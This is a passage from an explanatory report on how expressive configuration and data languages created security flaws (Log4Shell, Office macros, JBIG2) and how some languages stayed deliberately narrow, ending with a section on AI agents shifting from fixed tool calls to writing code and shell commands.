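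Thousands of other software packages contained Log4j, and nobody had a list of them, so many organisations first had to find out whether they were using it. One US federal department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board was somewhat surprised that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It cautioned that nobody had reliable figures on exploitation, because many organisations didn't collect them and reporting was mostly voluntary.

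Log4j's developers needed several attempts to shut off the routes by which a stranger's text could trigger a lookup:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Log4j no longer expands lookups in messages by default, and JNDI has tighter limits |
| 2.16.0 | Log4j can't expand lookups in messages at all, and JNDI is off by default |
| 2.17.0 | When Log4j expands a lookup while recording an event, it never expands the result again |

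The Apache Log4j developers completely removed the expansion of lookups in messages. They kept Ko's JNDI lookup as an option, but warned in the announcement of version 2.16.0 that using JNDI in an unprotected setting was a large security risk. In notes on version 2.17.0, they explained that only the configuration and the logging software itself should trigger a lookup, never text from users. One developer would have liked the code to treat trusted lookups and user text as different types of data, so that the two couldn't be mixed up, but thought this was impractical in such a large and widely used library.

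The basic attack used a single lookup, with no loop, condition or stored data, so it did not depend on universality. A format that could only fetch one item from an address the attacker chose would have been just as dangerous, provided that Java ran that item.

Expressive power did make the defenders' job harder. One lookup could contain another, so attackers could write the same request in many ways, and firewalls that searched for suspicious text could miss some of them. Lookups could also produce text that contained more lookups. Version 2.17.0 fixed a flaw of this kind that let an attacker stop an application from working by making Log4j expand text repeatedly. This was less serious than a JNDI lookup, which could give the attacker control of the application.

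The Board thought that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have found the problem, but the volunteers who ran the project had no resources for one. That reviewer would have needed unusual foresight, because the earliest public warning on the Board's list dates from 2015, and the conference talk on how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code came in 2016. By then, the maintainers had known for two years that Log4j expanded lookups in messages, so a reviewer in 2016 might have connected the two facts more easily than one in 2013.

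Grobmeier, in *Teaching Logging*, describes Log4Shell from a maintainer's point of view as "a feature we added, forgot, and someone discovered how to exploit". That description fits the JNDI lookup better than it fits message expansion, which the team knew about and chose to keep. Backward compatibility can make a convenient feature permanent even if hardly anyone uses it.

If a similar flaw appears, the project's first proposed fix will now be to delete the feature, and the team will release that fix unless somebody finds a better one in time. Developers can publish new features as separate packages, which may join the project if they become popular. Karwasz explains in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that Log4j 3 divides most of the library's core into modules, so an application needs to include only the parts it uses. He also reports that two people still do most of the work on Log4j.

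Apache Log4j's developers kept its expressive configuration language but limited who could write in it, much as Linux barred unprivileged users from eBPF. According to the project's published threat model, configurations can run arbitrary code and the programmer must control them.

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. In July 2024, about 10% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to the FOSDEM talk.

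### Office macros

In the 1990s Microsoft deliberately gave Excel and then Word a full programming language, Visual Basic for Applications, for writing macros. Macros let people automate repetitive work, such as reformatting a monthly report. They could change files, start other programs and send email through Outlook. A macro was part of the document, so anyone who received the document also received the program.

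The expressiveness mainly surprised the people who opened these files. They thought they were reading a letter or a spreadsheet, but the document could run code with their permissions. In 1999 the Melissa virus spread as a Word document that emailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book.

Microsoft responded with warnings and, later, a yellow bar with a button that turned on a document's macros. This left the decision to the reader, so attackers tried to trick readers into clicking the button, for example by claiming in the document that the text was encrypted or came from a newer version of Word.

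In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office on Windows would block macros by default in files from the internet. Windows already marks such files when people download them or save them from an email. Instead of a button to enable macros, Office would show a red bar with a link to an explanation. People who trusted a file could still unblock it in its properties, and companies could set their own rules.

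The change began reaching customers that spring, but in early July Microsoft started to reverse it, citing feedback. Some customers had complained that it was too hard to unblock files they needed for work. Many learned about the reversal only when they noticed the old button had returned, and security specialists objected strongly. Microsoft said the reversal was temporary, clarified its instructions, and resumed the change about two weeks after reversing it.

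Microsoft changed which documents could use the macro language without extra effort, but kept every command in the language. That probably made the change possible, since businesses had built large amounts of work on macros and a weaker language would have broken it. This reliance on macros also explains the delay. Word macro viruses had been circulating since 1995, but every tighter default inconvenienced customers who had done nothing wrong. Many criminals meanwhile switched to other kinds of attachment, such as disk images and shortcut files, so blocking macros hindered one popular method without ending attacks by email.

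### JBIG2

JBIG2 is a format for compressing black-and-white scans. If the letter "e" appears 300 times on a page, the file can store its shape once and list the places where it belongs. The printed copies differ slightly, so the format also has commands that combine pieces of the picture pixel by pixel, using logical operations like "and" and "or". Such Boolean logic is one of Gwern's warning signs.

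In September 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, disclosed an attack it found on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It attributed the attack to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. The attack arrived in a message and worked without the activist opening anything. Apple released a fix that month. In December, Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, published an analysis of the attack.

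The phone's JBIG2 decoder had a memory bug that let commands in a file, which normally rearrange only the dots in an image, act on memory outside the picture. The bug alone would have let the attackers damage memory but given them no obvious way to find what they needed there. According to Beer and Groß, the attackers used more than 70,000 commands to build a small computer, including circuits for adding and comparing 64-bit numbers. This computer searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic needed for the next stage of the attack.

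The attackers could have avoided much of this work if they had been able to exchange messages with the phone during the attack. They could have read some of its memory, done the calculations on their own computers, and sent back the next step. But they could send only one file, so it had to contain the whole attack. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* counts JBIG2 as a weird machine that a memory bug let attackers use against dissidents. The attack is probably the best public example of one that succeeded because a data format could compute.

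The decoder's authority also helped the attackers, because the phone processed this file outside the sandbox Apple had built to handle incoming messages. The file's name suggested it was a GIF, a common format for short animations, but the phone ignored the name and identified the format from the file's contents. This gave strangers access to more than 20 image decoders, though users mostly wanted to send each other animations. Apple later reduced the number of formats the phone would accept in this way and moved GIF decoding into the sandbox.

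### Whether a weaker language would have helped

None of these attacks needed a Turing-complete language. Log4Shell took one lookup. Melissa looped over at most 50 addresses, which a program in Karper's FOR language could also do if it had permission to send email. The computer in the JBIG2 file was elaborate, but a decoder that runs a list of commands once will reach the end. Even a correct proof that every program in all three formats terminates would have left the same security problems in place.

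Language-theoretic security's advice to use the simplest language that does the job is stricter than avoiding universality, so it would have helped more. A log message only has to record text, so it needs no commands, and a logging library built on that principle would have been safe from Log4Shell. A phone that accepted only the image formats people actually sent would not have passed a stranger's file to the JBIG2 decoder. The advice doesn't work as well for Office, since many customers wanted a programming language in their documents.

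Limits on authority would have reduced the damage in all three cases. A server that could contact only a short list of approved addresses could not have fetched an attacker's code. The Board reports that some organisations protected themselves by filtering outgoing traffic while they waited for updates.

It is harder to say how often attacks depend on computation. Gwern's catalogue lists dozens of unexpectedly universal systems but describes real attacks on only a few. Attackers have little reason to build a computer out of an image format if the software will run their code directly, as Log4j did. They may do so more often as simpler methods stop working, and the effort put into the JBIG2 attack suggests that customers will pay for such attacks.

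## Languages that stayed narrow and what it cost

Some languages have kept their restrictions for years while users asked for more. Like TeX and Wikipedia's templates, these languages are not a random sample, but they can show what it takes to keep a language narrow.

| Language | What it leaves out | Who can refuse additions | Where the demand went |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Comments | Its designer | Variants with comments, and tools that strip them |
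| seccomp filters | Stored data and access to a program's memory | Linux kernel maintainers | Landlock, and programs outside the kernel |
| Starlark | Recursion, open-ended loops, file access | Google's Bazel team | Extension files, and the commands a build runs |
| CEL in Kubernetes | Expressions that could take too long | Kubernetes maintainers | Separate checking services |
| Cedar | General loops, text processing, macros | Amazon's Cedar team | Application code and templates |
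| Bitcoin Script | Loops, and 15 operations disabled in 2010 | Anyone who can prevent broad agreement | Other blockchains |
| Chrome's blocking rules | Extension code that judges each request | Google | Other browsers |

### JSON

JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, originally allowed comments, which are notes for human readers that software ignores. Its designer, Douglas Crockford, removed them. *Comments* (json.nlohmann.me), a documentation page for a C++ library, quotes his 2012 explanation that people were using comments to hold parsing directives, which are instructions for the software that reads the file. A program that obeyed a directive would read the file differently from one that skipped it, the kind of disagreement that worried Sassaman and colleagues.

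Crockford suggested that people who wanted comments in their JSON configuration files write them anyway, then strip them out with a tool called JSMin before a program reads the file. Many used other workarounds. The code editor VS Code accepts a variant of JSON with comments, and some people add a field named "comment" that their program ignores. Pluimers (2025), in *Douglas Crockford*, writes that people still ask why JSON lacks comments, about 25 years after it appeared.

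Crockford had to refuse comments in JSON only once. By the time JSON was popular, ordinary JSON software rejected files that contained comments, so nobody had to keep policing the format.

### seccomp

Seccomp lets a Linux program permanently give up the right to make certain requests to the kernel. Browsers use it to limit the damage if a malicious page takes over the process displaying that page. The program supplies a filter that uses each request's number and arguments to determine how the kernel handles it. Filters can use only part of the original BPF language. According to Salaün (2018) in *eBPF Seccomp filters*, this restriction gives attackers fewer ways into the kernel.

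Two maintainers kept seccomp's filter language, the old BPF, small for opposite reasons. Starovoitov rejected any extension because he wanted seccomp to adopt eBPF. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, agreed not to extend the old BPF but regularly resisted moving to eBPF. He writes in *seccomp feature development* (2020) that seccomp has had a significantly safer history than eBPF, largely because its developers tried to keep it as small and simple as possible. When Starovoitov complained that seccomp was too slow for production data centres, Cook replied that many of them used it. He preferred to speed it up with a table of yes-or-no answers, because most filters need nothing more, but said he would switch to eBPF if the filter language ever had to grow.

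In 2021 YiFei Zhu proposed writing seccomp filters in eBPF. One use was to let a container start a single program and then block it from starting any others, which requires a filter that remembers earlier events. Lutomirski (2021), in *eBPF seccomp filters*, generally favoured using the eBPF language, but he doubted that filters should store data and was even less convinced that they should read a program's memory. A program might change a file name in memory after the filter approves it but before the kernel uses it. He also valued seccomp's support for programs with no special privileges. eBPF had no adequate permission system for such programs, and Linux had been removing their access to it.

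A reader of LWN's *eBPF seccomp() filters* (2021) pointed out that the kernel translates seccomp filters into eBPF instructions before running them. The kernel limits what a filter's author can submit, but the software that runs the filter can do much more.

Landlock, which lets programs limit their own access to files, met some of the demand. Salaün first designed it as an extension of seccomp and then made it separate. A seccomp filter can also pass a request to a supervising program outside the kernel, and that program can be written in any language.

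### Starlark

Bazel, Google's tool for building software, reads its instructions from BUILD files. Bazel's predecessor could parse only simple BUILD files and ran the rest through Python first. According to Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017), this let engineers write their own macros but caused problems with maintenance, speed and safety, and made it harder to write other tools that read BUILD files. The team removed the Python step and wrote Starlark (then called Skylark), a restricted language that uses Python's syntax so that the team could migrate its existing code.

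Starlark programs can't read files or the clock, so the same code always produces the same result. After Bazel loads a file, its definitions become read-only, which lets Bazel load hundreds of files in parallel without one changing another's data. Bazel's *Starlark Language* also rules out recursion and bars BUILD files from defining functions. The language has no open-ended loops, and a program can't change a list while looping over it. Like programs in Karper's FOR, Starlark programs therefore always finish, but the language puts no useful limit on how long they take.

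Engineers who need functions put them in separate extension files. The build itself runs compilers and shell commands, which can do whatever their permissions allow. Starlark's restrictions make it easier to work out what a build will run, but they don't make it safe to build a stranger's project.

### CEL in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. Its users can define new kinds of object, such as a database cluster, and a central API server checks each object against rules. A rule that compared two fields used to need a webhook, a separate service that the API server calls. If a webhook fails, Kubernetes must either skip the check or refuse the request. Kubernetes' *KEP-2876* (2021) proposed writing these rules into the definition of each kind of object, as short expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL) such as `self.minReplicas <= self.maxReplicas`.

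CEL is deliberately not Turing-complete. Google Open Source Blog's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) explains that this makes it possible to compute the worst-case workload of any expression before running it. Kubernetes counts a simple comparison as 1 unit. It counts a regular expression as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text. This estimate is safe because CEL's matcher avoids the kind of search that overloaded Cloudflare. The server also counts units as an expression runs and stops it if it exceeds its limit. Kubernetes' *package cel* allows a million units for one expression, or about a tenth of a second, and ten million for all the rules on an object.

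The main difficulty is estimating how much computation a rule will need before anyone knows how long the lists will be. A request can be at most 3 megabytes, so a list of single digits, at two bytes each, could have about 1.5 million items. A rule that compares every item with every other might need more than two trillion comparisons. If the author declares that the list has at most 100 items, the same rule needs 10,000.

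The server can reject relatively simple rules when their writers don't declare such limits. *Exceeded Your Validation Cost Budget* (Speed, 2024) discusses some that the server estimated would need more than 100 times the allowed computation. Declaring a limit didn't always help. Red Hat describes a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that could hold either a number or text, so rules that were within the allowance were rejected until developers fixed the bug.

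CEL has still grown, with Kubernetes adding functions for quantities in version 1.29, IP addresses in 1.31 and software version numbers in 1.34. Its developers can estimate how much computation each function takes, so they can add functions and still limit running time. They initially rejected a function for replacing text with regular expressions, partly because it could use a dangerous amount of memory. Checks that need the network still require a webhook.

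### Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what in an application. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, say that expressive power is in tension with speed, safety and analysis. They left out general loops and side effects, and designed the language so that a tool can translate policies into logical formulas that a solver can always decide.

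The solver can compare two sets of policies and either prove that they allow the same requests or find a request that only one of them allows. In one example, a to-do list application lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a separate policy forbids interns from creating lists. When someone merges the two, the solver finds that interns can no longer see their own lists, because the merged policy excludes them from both actions. The solver took 75 milliseconds on average to answer questions about the researchers' example policies.

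Cedar's groups can contain other groups, but never in a circle. Even this simple rule would make the solver's problem undecidable if the translation stated it for all possible groups. It is enough to state it for the users, groups and resources that a policy refers to, which are always finite in number.

Eline's *Cedar Function Macros* (March 2024) proposed letting policy authors name an expression, leave blanks in it and reuse it. The idea came from a request for a way to compare software version numbers. Mike Hicks, another Cedar developer, argued that macros would make policies easier to read without adding expressive power, since Cedar could expand them before any analysis.

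Emina Torlak, who also works on Cedar, objected that with macros, readers could no longer tell from a policy's text how much computation it required. At the time, the computation grew at worst with the square of the size of the policy and its input. But if a macro uses its argument twice and an author nests it n deep, the expanded policy contains 2^n copies of the argument. Every service that used Cedar would also have to store and manage macros, and Torlak estimated that Cedar itself would need about 10,000 more lines of code. Other participants feared that Cedar would gradually become a general-purpose language. In May the team recorded that it had no consensus and proposed to restart the discussion if it found ten use cases.

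### Bitcoin Script and smart contracts

Bitcoin Script, which has no loops, states the conditions for spending a payment, such as a valid signature from its owner. In August 2010 Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, disabled 15 of the language's operations after people found bugs, at least one of which could crash the computers that run the network. One of the 15, `OP_CAT`, joins two pieces of data, so a script could double an item's size by joining it to a copy of itself. Doing this 40 times turns one byte into more than a terabyte and, as with XML's entities, requires no loop.

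Developers have campaigned to bring some of these operations back. Ethan Heilman and Armin Sabouri proposed restoring `OP_CAT` with a limit of 520 bytes on the result, which removes the original danger. Rusty Russell proposed restoring many more, with a limit on each script's computation, much as Kubernetes does for CEL. Supporters want payments that restrict where the money can go next, so that a thief who steals a key can't immediately empty an account. Opponents worry that people will use these operations to build things nobody has foreseen.

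Nakamoto could disable the operations in one software release, but restoring them requires broad agreement among the people who run Bitcoin, so a determined minority can delay it for years. Some users left for other blockchains instead. Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, restored several of the operations in 2018, and Ethereum's founders made Turing-completeness one of its main attractions.

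Ethereum popularised smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Mistakes in them are expensive, and hard to correct because a deployed contract generally can't be changed. *Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (Soud, Hjálmtýsson and Hamdaqa, 2023) mentions an attacker who gained control of $50 million through a flaw in one contract. The paper surveys 36 languages and reports that 54% were Turing-complete, although its own list shows 18, or 50%. Most of the languages were unfinished, but the proportion was also half among the eight rated as stable.

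Some of the classifications are debatable, because several languages are described as supporting loops and recursion but not as Turing-complete. The near-even split still shows that costly errors alone don't lead designers to choose a narrow language. Ethereum lets programmers write loops but limits running time with a runtime check, which charges for each step and stops a contract when its payment runs out.

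A narrow contract language may not keep the whole system narrow either. RIDE has no loops or recursion, but Soud and colleagues explain that a program can spread a computation over many transactions, with the blockchain providing the repetition. Isovalent's Game of Life similarly used eBPF timers to provide repetition.

### Chrome's blocking rules

Ad blockers for Chrome used to run their own code on every request a web page made to decide whether to block it. Google announced a replacement in 2018. An ad blocker now gives Chrome a list of rules, such as "block images from this address", and Chrome applies them itself. Google said this would make browsing faster and more private.

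The draft allowed 30,000 rules per extension, and developers objected that popular blocking lists were much longer. Google announced in 2019 that it would raise the limit to 150,000, and by late 2023 an extension could include more than 300,000. Google also raised the number of rules an extension could add while running from 5,000 to 30,000.

Google's concessions mainly allowed more rules, and it still didn't let extensions run code to judge each request. Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, made a reduced version that works within the new system. The full version still runs in Firefox, which kept the older method. The privacy gain is also smaller than the design suggests, because extensions with the right permissions can still observe requests, even though they can't block them with their own code.

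### What users paid

Cedar's users may have to copy the same comparison into many policies. For example, comparing two version numbers takes nested conditions for the major, minor and patch numbers, and anyone who finds a mistake must correct it in every copy.

Some of the work that a narrow language excludes also moves to places where its guarantees don't apply. Cedar leaves out most operations for reformatting text because they would interfere with automated analysis, so its *Security requirement* requires application developers to put addresses and identifiers in one standard form before they ask for a decision. If an application treats upper-case and lower-case identifiers as the same but a policy forbids only one spelling, someone could get around the policy by using the other. The solver won't find this mistake even if it analyses the policy perfectly, because the mistake is in the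 application.

Vendors of more expressive languages use such limits in their marketing. In *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar*, Styra, the company behind the Rego policy language, highlights Rego's flexibility for jobs such as checking network and infrastructure settings. Cutler and colleagues emphasize Cedar's speed, reporting that it was 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego on their examples. Both comparisons promote a product, and neither shows how many users chose a language because of its limits or in spite of them.

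### Why these languages stayed narrow

Having an owner who can refuse new features clearly helps keep a language narrow, but it isn't enough. Knuth, Microsoft and HashiCorp all had that power and chose to add features. A single owner isn't necessary either, since Bitcoin's users have kept Script narrow by failing to agree on changes. An owner may also refuse for selfish reasons. Critics of Chrome's rules point out that Google earns most of its money from advertising.

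The owner of a restricted language has a reason to refuse new features that would break a guarantee users value. If CEL had open-ended loops, Kubernetes could no longer estimate in advance how much computation an expression needs. If Starlark could read the clock, Bazel would lose reproducible results. Wikipedia's old template language no longer had a comparable guarantee by the time Lua replaced it.

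But a guarantee only limits how expressive a language can become, and its developers may stop short of that limit. In the debate over adding macros to Cedar, Torlak wrote that "Cedar won't become Turing complete", and Hicks agreed that it had to remain analysable. Macros would have met both conditions, but they stalled because some developers thought the need too small to justify the extra work and complexity. CEL, meanwhile, gained functions for comparing version numbers, the task that had started Cedar's debate.

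It probably matters who would be harmed if the guarantee were lost. Kernel maintainers would have to fix the security holes that expanding seccomp would introduce, and a slow CEL expression can delay an API server that everyone in an organisation depends on. Log4j's maintainers kept a risky feature whose worst effects were on other people's servers. Seven cases are too few to establish this, but it would explain why some owners refuse requests that others grant.

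All seven languages also had an outlet, a place where people could do what the language didn't allow. An outlet makes it easier for the owner to turn down a feature, because the user isn't left stuck. TeX's modifiable source code was an outlet too, but an outlet reduces the pressure to add features only if people can share what they make with it.

### Where the outlet sits

People often get around a narrow language's limits by writing a program that generates files in it, an approach Google's engineers recommend for configuration. A company might use Python to produce its Cedar policies. This weakens the argument that a restricted language is easier to maintain, because someone now has to understand both the policies and the Python. Eline made a similar objection to external templates. Because they treat a policy as plain text, they can produce invalid policies, and error messages refer to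 generated text that the author never wrote. Each service might also invent its own incompatible templates.

The security boundary can survive when a script generates the policy. Cedar reads only the finished policy, so its solver can analyse one from a Python script as easily as a handwritten one. An attacker who takes over the script can still write a harmful policy, such as one that lets everybody read everything, but not one that loops forever or opens a network connection. The script's own permissions still need limits, as with Google's generated configuration.

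A narrow language's limits offer less protection against code that runs outside the language. A Kubernetes webhook, a shell command in a Bazel build and the code that normalizes identifiers for Cedar all run with their own authority, and an error in any of them can do harm that the language itself could not.

Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, propose that language designers decide in advance where to run computation that the kernel's verifier might reject. Programmers would write in a small language for one job, such as finding slow requests to the kernel. Its compiler could always fall back on a few tiny eBPF programs that the language's developers had already tested against the verifier. For slow requests, these programs would only record when each request starts and ends, and an ordinary program outside the kernel would match the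 times and find the longest delays. That program can use any loop, but sending it every record takes time, so the researchers also want compilers to move as much work into the kernel as the verifier will accept.

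## Why AI agents moved from fixed tool calls to writing code

The first widely used interface for AI agents was the tool call. In June 2023, OpenAI began letting developers describe functions to its models, such as a weather lookup, which the models could then request. By mid-2026, OpenAI and several other companies also let models submit whole programs.

These companies say that code saves money and time and lets agents handle more tools. How much it saves matters to anyone who hopes to keep an agent's interface narrow. Some customers will pay a little extra for an interface they can check, but few will accept one that can't do the tasks they need.

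### From function calls to shells

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can't run a function itself. *Code Mode*, a September 2025 Cloudflare article by Varda and Pai, describes how an agent answers a question about the weather in Austin, Texas. To call a tool, the model writes an opening marker, the function's name and the city in JSON, and a closing marker. When the software running the model detects the closing marker, it pauses the model and passes the request to the agent's program, which calls the weather service. The software then adds the answer to the model's input, and the model continues writing.

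Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. A year later, the company reported that people had built thousands of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools in MCP's standard format, and that some agents had access to hundreds or thousands of tools. With MCP, models still chose tools from a list, but the list was much longer.

Researchers had already tried letting models write code instead. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) traces the idea to PAL and Program of Thoughts, two methods in which a model wrote Python to solve arithmetic problems. In 2024, CodeAct extended this to actions, so an agent could write a short Python program in place of a JSON tool call.

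Agents that write software had a more obvious need for code, because they have to run the programs they change. Many used a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, usually bash. In tests of SWE-agent in 2024, commands designed for a model to view and edit files raised its success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell. This advantage seems to have shrunk as models improved. According to Yang and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only bash, has solved more than 74% of the problems in a standard test taken from real software projects. SWE-bench, which runs that test, now has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that uses mini-SWE-agent for every model.

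In September 2025, Cloudflare's Code Mode combined the two approaches by letting a model write a program that calls MCP tools. Anthropic recommended a similar method in November. On 1 December, the agent platform company Letta (2025) announced that any model on its platform could write Python scripts that call tools.

OpenAI then added both kinds of interface to its own service. InfoQ's *OpenAI Extends the Responses API to Serve as a Foundation* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI introduced a shell tool and a hosted workspace where the commands run, so developers no longer had to build one. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.2 and later models to propose shell commands. Vaughan's *Programmatic Tool Calling* (2026) reports that the second interface arrived with the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. This interface lets a model write JavaScript that calls tools in parallel, repeats calls in loops,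 and keeps the results out of the model's input.

Fixed tool calls are still in use. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the documentation for the July feature, says the developer decides whether a model may call each tool directly, from a program, or either way. For example, a developer could let programs search a customer database but require a direct call for each refund.

### One task done both ways

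Anthropic illustrates the difference with an office task. A user asks an agent to fetch the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to the customer's record in Salesforce, a program for managing sales. The agent has one tool for reading Drive documents and another for updating Salesforce records.

With separate tool calls, the model first fetches the document and reads the whole transcript. It then has to reproduce the whole transcript as an argument in the call that updates the record. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a two-hour meeting produces about 18,000 words, or roughly 25,000 tokens. Reading and rewriting the transcript therefore takes about 50,000 tokens, which matches Anthropic's estimate.

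The model writes a short script that fetches the transcript, stores it in a variable and passes that variable to Salesforce. A sandbox runs the script, and the transcript never enters the model's input.

| Step | What the model handles with separate calls | What it handles with one script |
|---|---|---|
| Request the transcript | A short call | A script of a few lines |
| Receive the transcript | Reads about 25,000 tokens | Nothing |
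| Attach it to the record | Writes about 25,000 tokens | Nothing |
| Confirm the result | Reads a short message | Reads a short message |

Copying a long document costs more and gives the model a chance to make mistakes. The first method fails completely if the document is longer than the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

The gap grows faster when a task involves many calls. Suppose an agent has to add up 200 orders of 500 tokens each and requests them one at a time. The model processes all the earlier results again each time it continues, so it handles 500 tokens after the first order, 1,000 after the second, and 100,000 after the last. With n orders of r tokens each, the total is r × n(n+1)/2, or about 10 million tokens here. The real bill would be lower, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and a model can often request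 several orders at once. But a script can loop over the orders and print only their sum, so the model reads almost nothing however many orders there are.

Both methods use the same two tools in the transcript task, so the script has no more authority than the separate calls. But when the script runs, the model doesn't read the transcript, so it has no chance to notice if the transcript comes from the wrong meeting. The script attaches whatever Drive returns. The model also can't be misled by a document it never reads. This gives some protection against prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions.

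Anthropic describes a related privacy benefit. When an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, the software between the model and the tools can send the real details to Salesforce while showing the model only a placeholder for each email address and phone number.

### Which savings need a programming language

Most agents give the model a description of every available tool before it reads the user's request. Anthropic suggests storing these descriptions as files, so that the model can look through the folders and open only the two or three it needs. The largest reduction Anthropic reports, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 (98.7%), comes from a worked example rather than a benchmark. The company attributes this reduction to loading fewer tool descriptions.

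An agent can save tokens in this way without writing programs. In the same article, Anthropic mentions a tool that searches the descriptions and returns the relevant ones. A model could use that tool and then make ordinary calls, and software could check each call as before.

Small changes to the tools could also keep much of the data from passing through the model. The Drive tool could return a reference number for the transcript, and the Salesforce tool could accept that number in place of the text. A spreadsheet tool could filter 10,000 rows and return five. An order tool could accept 200 order numbers and return the total for those orders.

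However, somebody would have to think of, build and maintain each of these features for every tool that needed it. Wikipedia's template language grew through requests for features like these. A model that can write programs can do the filtering, adding and looping itself, including in combinations that the tools' designers never considered. This convenience probably explains the change better than the 98.7% does.

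Another reason, according to Varda and Pai, is that models write code better than tool calls. They report that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, through code, but they give no figures. They suggest training data as a possible explanation, since it includes code from millions of real projects, while its examples of tool calls mostly come from artificial exercises that the models' developers made. Tool designers therefore simplify their tools for models, even though the same models can use the full interfaces that programmers use.

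The explanation may also become less relevant, because companies can train models on whatever interface they prefer. OpenAI trains its models to use a shell, and leaderboards now test them with one. As models get better at using a shell, developers have more reason to provide one, and companies then have more reason to train for it. Companies have less reason to train models on a narrow interface that few customers use.

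Running code written by a model requires safeguards that tool calls do not. Anthropic warns that developers need a secure sandbox, resource limits, and monitoring. An agent with access to files can also save a program that worked and reuse it later, gradually building its own tools. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, but it also makes the agent harder to describe in advance, because the developer's original list of tools no longer shows what the agent can do in a single step.

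### Vercel's database agent

Vercel, which sells web hosting and software for building agents, has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about company data. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) summarises Vercel's account of rebuilding d0. The first version had 18 specialised tools, including one each for searching the data catalogue, working out how to combine tables, and checking query syntax. Vercel's engineers had expected the model to get lost among the tables or invent table names. Unusual questions kept requiring new fixes, and every new model meant adjusting the system again.

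The engineers replaced almost all of these tools with a shell in a sandbox. The sandbox held the files describing the company's data, and the model could search and read them with ordinary commands. Qu calls the result a filesystem agent in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*. The agent kept a separate tool for running SQL queries.

| | 18 specialised tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
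| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

The reported rise in success from 80% to 100% therefore comes from one question. If the two versions were equally good and one of the ten attempts failed, the failure would be the old version's half the time. The improvement in speed is more impressive, but the old version's reported average of 12 steps is inconsistent with its worst run, which took 100 steps. Five runs that included it would average at least 20. ZenML adds that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, may account for some of the improvement. Vercel's engineers said the method worked only because their files already explained the data well.

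In *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, Vercel reports a similar change in another agent. After the company replaced most of the agent's custom tools with a shell and access to files, the cost of summarising a sales call fell from about $1.00 to $0.25. Vercel says the summaries improved too.

The shell gave the new d0 less extra power than one might expect. Vercel says the agent queries the company's data through a read-only connection, so it can't change or delete anything there. The old version could already run SQL, which can express any computation if the database accepts recursive queries. The shell mainly made it easier for the model to find out what the data meant. Engineers also no longer had to write a tool for each new business measure people wanted to ask about.

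Vercel then ran a larger comparison with Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) asked agents questions about software bug reports and proposed changes. Some questions were simple, such as how many open reports mention "security". Others required matching a report with a later change described as a fix for it. One agent could query a database, another could use bash to search the same data in files, and a third had only basic tools for searching and reading files.

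| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
| Bash | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |
| Search and read tools | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |

The bash agent wrote sophisticated commands but did worse than the agent with two simple file tools. Some of its failures came from the test. Commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out because the software was checking 68,000 files, and five questions had wrong or ambiguous expected answers. The SQL agent's first score of 100% was probably too high, because matching a faulty answer key probably meant making the same mistakes. After the two companies fixed these problems, the gap narrowed considerably, although Goyal still recommends SQL for data with a clear structure.

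An agent with both bash and a database was the most reliable. It queried the database and then searched the files to check the answer. It consistently scored 100%, while the SQL agent occasionally made mistakes, but it used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent. Vercel's experience with d0 is consistent with this result, because d0 also had both a shell and SQL. The tests suggest that a language designed for a job usually does it with the fewest tokens, and that a general language helps with whatever the specialized language's designers left out.

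### A controlled comparison

Vercel changed its tools, its instructions and possibly its model at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Yang and colleagues changed only the tools. They gave coding agents one of three sets:

- The full set had the agent's usual tools for reading, searching and editing files, along with a shell.
- The bash-only set kept the shell and the tools for looking at files but removed the ones for editing them.
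- The code-only set had a single tool that ran Python or bash and remembered its variables from one call to the next.

They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent, with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted 93 computation tasks, such as processing a data file, and 100 tasks that required changes to existing software. It attempted every task three times with each set of tools, for almost 3,500 runs in total.

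The table compares the code-only set with the cheaper of the other two, which was bash-only for computation and the full set for changes to software. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

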